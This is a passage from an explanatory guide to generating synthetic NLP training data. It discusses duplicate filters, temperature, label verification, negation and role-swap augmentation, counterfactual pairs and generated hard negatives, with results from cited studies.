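Lingo and Chhajer tested the system by generating 1,000 ideas for exam questions in biology and computer science. With plain prompting, 34% of the ideas in the last 50 batches were near-duplicates of ideas in the first 50, compared with none under their system. But they defined near-duplicates with the same similarity cutoff as their system's filter, so any method with this filter would score zero.

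The rejection rates are better evidence that showing the generator its earlier ideas helps. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote ideas for sustainable packaging without seeing earlier ones, the filter rejected 30.1% of them as duplicates. With the full system, the filter rejected 11.0%. Generating 1,000 candidates with GPT-5 mini cost about $0.50.

The probability estimates seem to contribute little as a filter. Of 1,000 packaging ideas from plain prompting, 852 had estimates of 0.10 or more. But once the prompt asked for ideas below 0.10, the probability filter removed nothing, and every rejected idea was a duplicate. The generator may have produced more unusual ideas or just given lower numbers. The estimates also had almost no correlation (−0.065) with an idea's distance from the centre of the dataset. Developers who use verbalized sampling shouldn't take the stated probabilities literally either.

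A strict duplicate filter can leave too few examples per label. Lingo and Chhajer trained a classifier to predict the category the generator had given each idea. In the exam domain, 919 of 1,000 ideas passed the filters, but they were spread over so many categories that dropping categories with fewer than ten examples left only 197 ideas for training. In a comparison limited to the largest categories, the classifier had 54 training examples and an F1 score of 12.7%. Relaxing the similarity cutoff to 0.90 increased the training examples to 164 and the F1 score to 44.9%.

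Plain prompting scored much higher, at 83.8% with 355 examples. But Lingo and Chhajer tested each classifier on held-out ideas from its own generated dataset, and near-duplicates in both the training and test sets make such a test easier. The higher score therefore doesn't show that repetitive data is better. Testing the classifiers on real exam questions would show which data was more useful.

A cutoff of 0.85 can also discard negated sentences, since embeddings often place them very close to the originals.

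*Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy* (2023) describes a method that counts the tokens in the dataset so far and makes the frequent ones less likely in new examples. This can also suppress words that an accurate example needs.

### Why raising the temperature does little

Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities for every word choice in a text, including choices where only one word is correct. Suppose a generator sets 95% of its news stories in the United States, and each of a story's 100 tokens has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining it. If each choice is between two options, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 reduces the share of American stories only to 81%. But the chance of an error that ruins the story rises to 3.1% per token, and the share of stories without one falls from 90% to 4%.

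Real models may tolerate high temperatures better than this, but the benefit is still small. In a separate test on the news task, Yu and colleagues' classifier was 76.0% accurate with simple prompts at a temperature of 1, 76.8% at 1.5 and 76.6% at 2. With attributed prompts, its accuracy fell from 81.3% at a temperature of 1 to 79.5% at 2. A moderate increase can still help when combined with other methods. Zhang and colleagues found that it improved the balance of diversity and quality when used with verbalized sampling. Some models don't let users change the temperature, as Lingo and Chhajer found with GPT-5 mini.

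### Variety and correctness

An attribute can make a label wrong. For news about the economy, GPT-3.5 generated the subtopic "effect of trade tariffs on manufacturing companies", which fits the class "international business" just as well. Yu and colleagues therefore used the model to list the five classes most similar to each class and to check each subtopic against them. They removed any subtopic that also fitted one of these classes. This raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points for news and 4.4 for Amazon reviews, so it accounted for a large part of the gain from attributed prompts.

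Attributes drawn independently can also contradict each other. For example, a six-year-old patient might have a thirty-year history of smoking. *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (2026) cites work that avoids this with conditional sampling, where the value of one attribute limits the choice of the next. A developer could draw the patient's age first and then a medical history that is possible at that age. Simula similarly combines only compatible taxonomies, to avoid requests such as a horror novel for toddlers.

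Developers can also have a model check the finished examples. For tasks with correct answers, Simula asks in separate requests whether an answer is correct and whether it is incorrect, because models tend to agree with whatever a question suggests. The benefit of such a check is easy to calculate. Let μ be the share of generated answers that are correct, a the probability that the check accepts a correct answer, and b the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The share of correct answers among those accepted is then

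μa/(μa + (1 − μ)b)

If μ is 0.8, a is 0.9 and b is 0.3, the check raises accuracy from 80% to 92% and discards 22% of the examples. If a and b are equal, it discards examples without improving accuracy. This is a risk when the same model writes and checks the answers, since it may not recognise its own mistakes. Davidson and colleagues found that the check was less effective on a model's own answers than on answers they had deliberately corrupted.

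Simula's check rejected 2% to 9% of the examples for four of the tasks but 61% for the law exams, where Gemini 2.5 Flash answered only 57% of the real questions correctly. On that task, adding more examples improved the trained model only when they were the least complex ones. A developer should therefore test the generator on real questions before asking it for harder or more unusual ones.

Like other filters, such a check can remove unusual examples. On a set of mathematics problems, the examples that Simula's check rejected were harder on average than those it accepted. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), a paper on a framework for generating data, warns that checks can also remove text in dialect. It adds that checks can't catch errors they weren't designed to find, so people still need to read some of the examples.

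Selecting examples for both quality and variety can reduce this loss. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala had Qwen2.5-72B write sentences from given words in three ways: one at a time, several at once, and one at a time after explaining how the words were related. They discarded sentences that lacked a required word or that Gemini 2.5 Flash rated below 4 out of 10 for plausibility. For each set of words, they kept up to eight sentences that differed most from the others. They then ranked all the remaining sentences by plausibility plus distance from the rest of the dataset and kept the top 83,184.

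The table shows results for copies of Llama 3.1 8B trained on different datasets. The quality score combines GPT-4o's comparison with human sentences and the share of required words that the model used.

| Training data | Quality | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|
| Generated one at a time | 48.3 | 19.1 |
| Generated several at once | 40.4 | 23.4 |
| All three methods, before selection | 47.2 | 21.6 |
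| All three methods, after selection | 44.7 | 22.7 |
| Written by people | 27.2 | 21.2 |

Selection increased variety but slightly reduced quality, and the selected data still scored higher than the human-written data on both measures. The human data was a weak baseline because it contained near-duplicates and incomplete sentences and had only about two sentences per set of words. The first two rows also suggest that a trained model's output reflects the variety of its training data, although the two datasets also differed in quality.

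## How can missing negations, role swaps and labels be added?

A developer can prompt a model for more topics, personas and writing styles without getting a single role swap, because none of these instructions affects who does what to whom. Varied human text can have the same gap. Quora Question Pairs contains 400,000 pairs of real questions on many subjects, but *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) found that only about 1,000 of these pairs have the same words in a different order, and 80% of those mean the same thing. BERT models trained on Quora Question Pairs were over 90% accurate on its own test questions but only 33% accurate on pairs such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Adding about 12,000 such pairs to the training data raised the 33% to 85%.

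### A grid of patterns and labels

The developer of the 1,000 sentence pairs can plan them as a grid, with a row for each pattern and a column for each label. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) recommends a similar matrix for planning tests of language models. For training data, the procedure has five steps:

1. List the patterns that the task requires.
2. Cross them with the labels to get the cells of the grid.
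3. Generate examples for each cell by making small edits to existing pairs.
4. Have a person or another model label each result without seeing the intended label.
5. Count the examples left in each cell, and generate more where there are too few.

In the grid below, the premise is "The journalist interviewed the senator" unless the cell gives another one before the arrow.

| Pattern | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
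|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" in the hypothesis | The journalist did not ignore the senator. | The senator did not enjoy the interview. | The journalist did not interview the senator. |
| Roles swapped | The journalist met the senator. → The senator met the journalist. | The senator interviewed the journalist. | The journalist is older than the senator. → The senator is older than the journalist. |
| Neither | The journalist questioned the senator. | The interview lasted an hour. | The senator refused all interviews. |

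With about 111 pairs in each of the nine cells, every row has the same mix of labels, so neither "not" nor a role swap helps predict the label. The bottom row, which has neither, is needed because if every contradiction contained "not" or a role swap, a model could learn that a hypothesis without them is never a contradiction.

A language model can help list the patterns. In *UNMASK* (2026), a model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each with a true-or-false test that a program can run on any text. The developer can then use the same tests to count the examples in each cell. But a model that sees only existing examples is unlikely to propose a pattern missing from them, so the developer may have to add role swaps to the list by hand.

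Each of the five steps has precedents, but the experiments so far don't test all of them together.

### Edits that change the label and edits that don't

Whether a role swap changes the label depends on the verb. *Capturing Symmetry and Antisymmetry in Language Models through Symmetry-Aware Training Objectives* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2025) calls a relation r symmetric if r(x, y) implies r(y, x), and antisymmetric if r(x, y) implies that r(y, x) is false. "Met" is symmetric, so the swapped sentence follows from the original. "Is older than" is antisymmetric, so the swapped sentence contradicts the original. "Interviewed" is neither, so the swapped sentence is neutral.

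Yuan and Vlachos used facts from the public database Wikidata to build 400,000 swapped pairs with 14 relations, such as "is part of". A RoBERTa model (a later version of BERT) trained on MultiNLI scored 51.2%, about the same as guessing between the two labels. After training on 48 to 400 of the new examples, depending on the method, the models scored 100%. This doesn't show that they had learned to track roles, because every hypothesis in the dataset is a swap, so the relation alone determines the label. To prevent this shortcut, a developer can add pairs with the same relation and no swap, such as "The journalist, who is 60, is older than the senator" and "The journalist is older than the senator".

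Negating a whole hypothesis has a more predictable effect on its label. Entailment becomes contradiction, contradiction becomes entailment, and neutral stays neutral. A developer with equal numbers of affirmative hypotheses under the three labels can therefore negate a copy of each one to get equal numbers of negated hypotheses under each label.

This doesn't work for the homogeneous version of the 1,000 pairs, because all 333 contradictions already contain "not". Negating the 334 entailments would add 334 more contradictions with "not" and strengthen the shortcut. *Analyzing and Mitigating Negation Artifacts using Data Augmentation* (2025) describes a rule that inserts "not" and adjusts the label, and its example turns an entailment into a contradiction. The developer first needs affirmative contradictions such as "The journalist ignored the senator", which become entailments when negated.

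Some negations don't change the label. "The journalist, who was not wearing a tie, interviewed the senator" still entails that an interview took place. *ScoNe* (She and Bowman, 2023) contains sets of six examples with up to two negations, of which neither, one or both affect the label. By contrast, *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) kept only negated examples whose label had changed. This makes results before and after negation easier to compare in a test set, but a training set selected this way would teach a model that negation always changes the label.

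### Editing the premise instead

A developer can also keep the hypothesis and edit the premise, so that the same hypothesis appears under two labels and a model can't tell from the hypothesis alone which one is correct. Román Jaimes tested this on SNLI in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI*.

The first step was to find the two-word phrases w that most strongly indicate a label l, using the score

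log(number of times w occurs with l) × log[P(l | w)/P(l)]

"Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in SNLI's training hypotheses, always in contradictions. Since about a third of all pairs are contradictions, the phrase's score is roughly log 1,784 × log 3, or 8.2, the highest for the contradiction label.

GPT-5 mini then edited the premises of pairs containing such phrases, changing as few words as possible. It turned entailments into contradictions, contradictions into entailments, and neutral pairs into one or the other. Only pairs that both GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash approved stayed in the data. In the resulting validation set, half of the pairs with "nobody is" were contradictions and half were entailments.

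Román Jaimes fine-tuned ELECTRA-Small, a small model already trained on SNLI, on 14,631 edited pairs and their originals. With balanced sampling, the model also trained on an equal number of ordinary SNLI pairs, with a new sample drawn for each of three passes through the data. In the table, consistency is the share of cases in which the model labels both the original and the edited pair correctly.

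| Training | Accuracy on ordinary SNLI | Accuracy on original and edited pairs | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Original and edited pairs only | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| Balanced sampling | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

Balanced sampling kept the whole gain in consistency and avoided most of the loss on ordinary pairs. However, GPT-5 mini generated the edited pairs for both training and testing, so the model may have benefited from getting used to its edits. The edits also produced no neutral pairs, so "nobody is" still never occurs with the neutral label, and a model could learn that the phrase rules out that label.

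The judges also assumed that a premise describes everything in the scene. This suits SNLI, whose premises are photo captions, but in the running example it would make "A photographer was present" a contradiction instead of neutral.

### More kinds of negation

A developer who fills the grid only with "did not" will miss other kinds of negation, such as "nobody" and "unhappy". *Generating Diverse Negations from Affirmative Sentences* (Rodriguez Vasquez and Papadaki, 2024) presents NegVerse, a system that adds several kinds of negation to affirmative sentences. It uses grammatical rules to blank out places where a negation could go, such as a verb, an adjective or a determiner. A version of GPT-2, adapted with 362 example sentences, fills in the blanks. A filter then removes duplicates, sentences too different from the original, and sentences in which another model detects no negation. NegVerse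 rewrote "They were cooking dinner and serving it to their guests" with "weren't", "were not" and "didn't care for".

On SNLI, these sentences were closer to the originals than those from Polyjuice, an earlier rewriting system (normalised edit distance 0.20 versus 0.27), but the different versions of a sentence were also more alike (self-BLEU 0.63 versus 0.47). Some of this similarity is unavoidable, because sentences close to the same original will resemble one another. Self-BLEU is therefore a poor measure of whether the kinds of negation vary, and counting each kind would be a better test. Rodriguez Vasquez and Papadaki acknowledge that some expected forms with prefixes or suffixes are missing and that blanks at the end of a sentence can produce nonsense.

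A developer with a current generator could get similar variety by using the prompt to specify the kind of negation and its position, but would still need to check the labels.

### Why counterfactual data can disappoint

Training on counterfactual pairs, which are meant to teach a model which differences matter, has had mixed results. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa models on 1,700 SNLI pairs together with versions that crowd workers had minimally edited to change the label, about 8,300 pairs in total. These models did no better on MultiNLI than models trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. On a test that adds the harmless phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, they did worse than those models and worse than models trained on only the 1,700 original pairs.

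Minimal edits reduce variety because each edited pair repeats most of its original. The edited set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found another reason by training RoBERTa on one type of edit at a time. A model trained on 1,400 examples in which only inserted words changed the label was 79% accurate on other insertions but 55% accurate on edits involving negation. A model trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs was 69% accurate on the negation edits. If only insertions change the label, a model can learn to ignore everything else. Accuracy on MultiNLI rose when they included more types of edit without adding examples.

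The crowd workers' edits also strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. On MultiNLI pairs where the hypothesis contains a negation but does not contradict the premise, accuracy was 56% after training on the edited data and 63% after training on ordinary data.

In both studies, the crowd workers chose their own edits. A grid would give each type of edit and each label a fixed share, which would address both of Joshi and He's findings. The repeated wording would remain, so editing many different originals a few times each should work better than editing a few originals many times. Joshi and He also found that the edited SNLI data helped on MultiNLI only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples, a range that includes the set of 1,000.

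### When the generator's style gives the label away

Generated examples can create a new shortcut if they appear under only one label. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, found this in search models, which rank documents by how similar their embeddings are to that of a query. During training, such a model sees a relevant document and several hard negatives, which are documents that look relevant but don't answer the query. The loss is

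−log [exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ))]

where s⁺ is the query's similarity to the relevant document, s⁻ its similarity to a negative, and τ a constant. Each negative's weight in training is its share of the denominator, so a negative that the model already scores as dissimilar teaches it very little.

The researchers trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model using 15 real negatives per query (found by keyword search), 3 generated negatives, or both. The table shows the average NDCG@10 on four search tests. This score is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results, and its maximum is 100.

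| Negatives | Average score |
|---|---|
| Real | 64.65 |
| Generated | 1.71 |
| Real and generated | 63.05 |
| Real and generated, with the proposed fix | 66.55 |

Adding ordinary generated negatives to the real ones lowered the score on three of the four tests. The relevant documents were all real, so the model could reject generated text by its style without comparing it with the query. About 24% of the generated negatives formed embedding clusters that contained no other kind of text. At the start of training, a generated negative had 1.3 times the weight of a real one, but by the end it had less than 1% of that weight.

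Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that the generated negatives also kept pushing the model in the wrong direction, because the negatives' measured gradients stayed large. Large gradients are hard to reconcile with the negatives' tiny weight in the loss. The shortcut is enough to explain why the negatives stopped being useful, but it may not explain why they lowered the scores.

The proposed fix has two parts. First, a language model lists the requirements that the relevant document meets, such as naming the right person and the right year. It then writes a document that imitates the style of real ones but fails one of these requirements. This reduced the share of negatives in generated-only clusters from 24% to 3%. Second, an extra term in the training loss spreads the weight evenly among the generated negatives and keeps their total weight in proportion to their number. With 3 generated and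 15 real negatives, the target for the generated ones is 3/18 of the total weight.

The improved negatives and the extra term both helped on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. The score was 56.75 with real negatives only, 57.61 with the improved negatives, 57.11 with ordinary generated negatives and the extra term, and 59.02 with the improved negatives and the extra term together. A model trained only on the improved negatives averaged just 11.45 on the four tests, so better text was not enough by itself.

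Other researchers have used generated negatives successfully. In *Negative Matters*, Pan, Duan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 write four negatives per query, from easy to hard, and trained an embedding model on them in that order. Trained only on generated data, the model averaged 64.5 across 56 tests, compared with 63.4 for the best earlier method. The relevant documents were also generated, so the model couldn't use style to tell them from the negatives. The matching style may have helped, but it isn't essential, because the model did even better when the researchers added real queries and documents with generated negatives.

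A developer who has human-written pairs for the grid's common cells should therefore still have the generator write some of the examples in every cell.

### Letting people assign the labels

WANLI is the best-known example of combining a generator with human workers. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3 groups of examples, each built around an ambiguous MultiNLI pair, one for which a model's confidence in the correct label had varied widely during training. Crowd workers then labelled the pairs GPT-3 generated and could revise them.

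Only 3.54% of the pairs in the finished dataset, WANLI, are revised versions. Liu and colleagues asked for minimal changes because workers who revised more freely in trials had often brought back familiar shortcuts. WANLI's hypotheses contained fewer clues to the label than MultiNLI's. With the labels balanced, a classifier that saw only the hypothesis was 41.6% accurate on WANLI and 49.6% on a MultiNLI sample of the same size. But "not" and "no" still predicted the label to some extent, so varied patterns and human labels had not supplied enough examples of every combination of word and label.

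WANLI's shortage of contradictions also shows why step five is necessary. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3 had particular trouble copying contradictions, probably because it had learned from mostly coherent text. A developer can make up for such losses by generating extra candidates. If 40% of the candidates for a cell have the intended label, 111 finished pairs require about 278 candidates.

Adding the old data back can undo some of the improvement. A RoBERTa model trained on WANLI alone scored 89% on HANS, but one trained on both WANLI and MultiNLI scored 82%. Mixing in old data caused no such drop in Román Jaimes's experiment, perhaps because the old data made up half of the training examples, whereas MultiNLI made up about four fifths of the combined set.

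### When rules are safer than a generator

Rules are safer when grammar or a database determines the label. A program can turn "The journalist interviewed the senator" into "The senator was interviewed by the journalist" and label the pair entailment without interpreting either sentence. Rules can also vary the wording of a negation. Yoon and colleagues made four versions of each negated question by inserting "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", then checked the grammar and meaning. This avoids relying on a generator that may itself get negation wrong.

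A few hundred rule-based examples can have a large effect. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) swapped the subjects and objects of MultiNLI sentences and added the results to BERT's training data. With 101 of these examples, BERT was 53% accurate on the simple role swaps in HANS, and with 405 it got them all right. With 1,215, its accuracy on all the non-entailment pairs in HANS with full word overlap rose from 28% to 73%, without changing on MultiNLI. BERT also improved on sentence structures that weren't in the added data, such as relative clauses, but it still got most passives wrong.

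The rule did not check whether a swap was plausible, so it produced sentences such as "A lot of noise made the carriage". It also labelled every swap neutral, which Min and colleagues acknowledge is wrong for verbs like "met".

People can correct such labels, as they did for *PAWS*. Zhang, Baldridge and He had a program rearrange words of the same type within a sentence and used a language model to discard unnatural results. Five people then judged whether each rearranged sentence still meant the same as the original. Among the Wikipedia sentences, 88% of the rearranged versions had a different meaning. The researchers also translated sentences into German and back, and 95% of those versions kept their meaning. The method used to make a pair would therefore have given away its label. To prevent this, they also paired rearranged sentences with back-translated versions of the same originals,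 so back-translated text appeared under both labels. In the finished Wikipedia set, 44% of the pairs had the same meaning.
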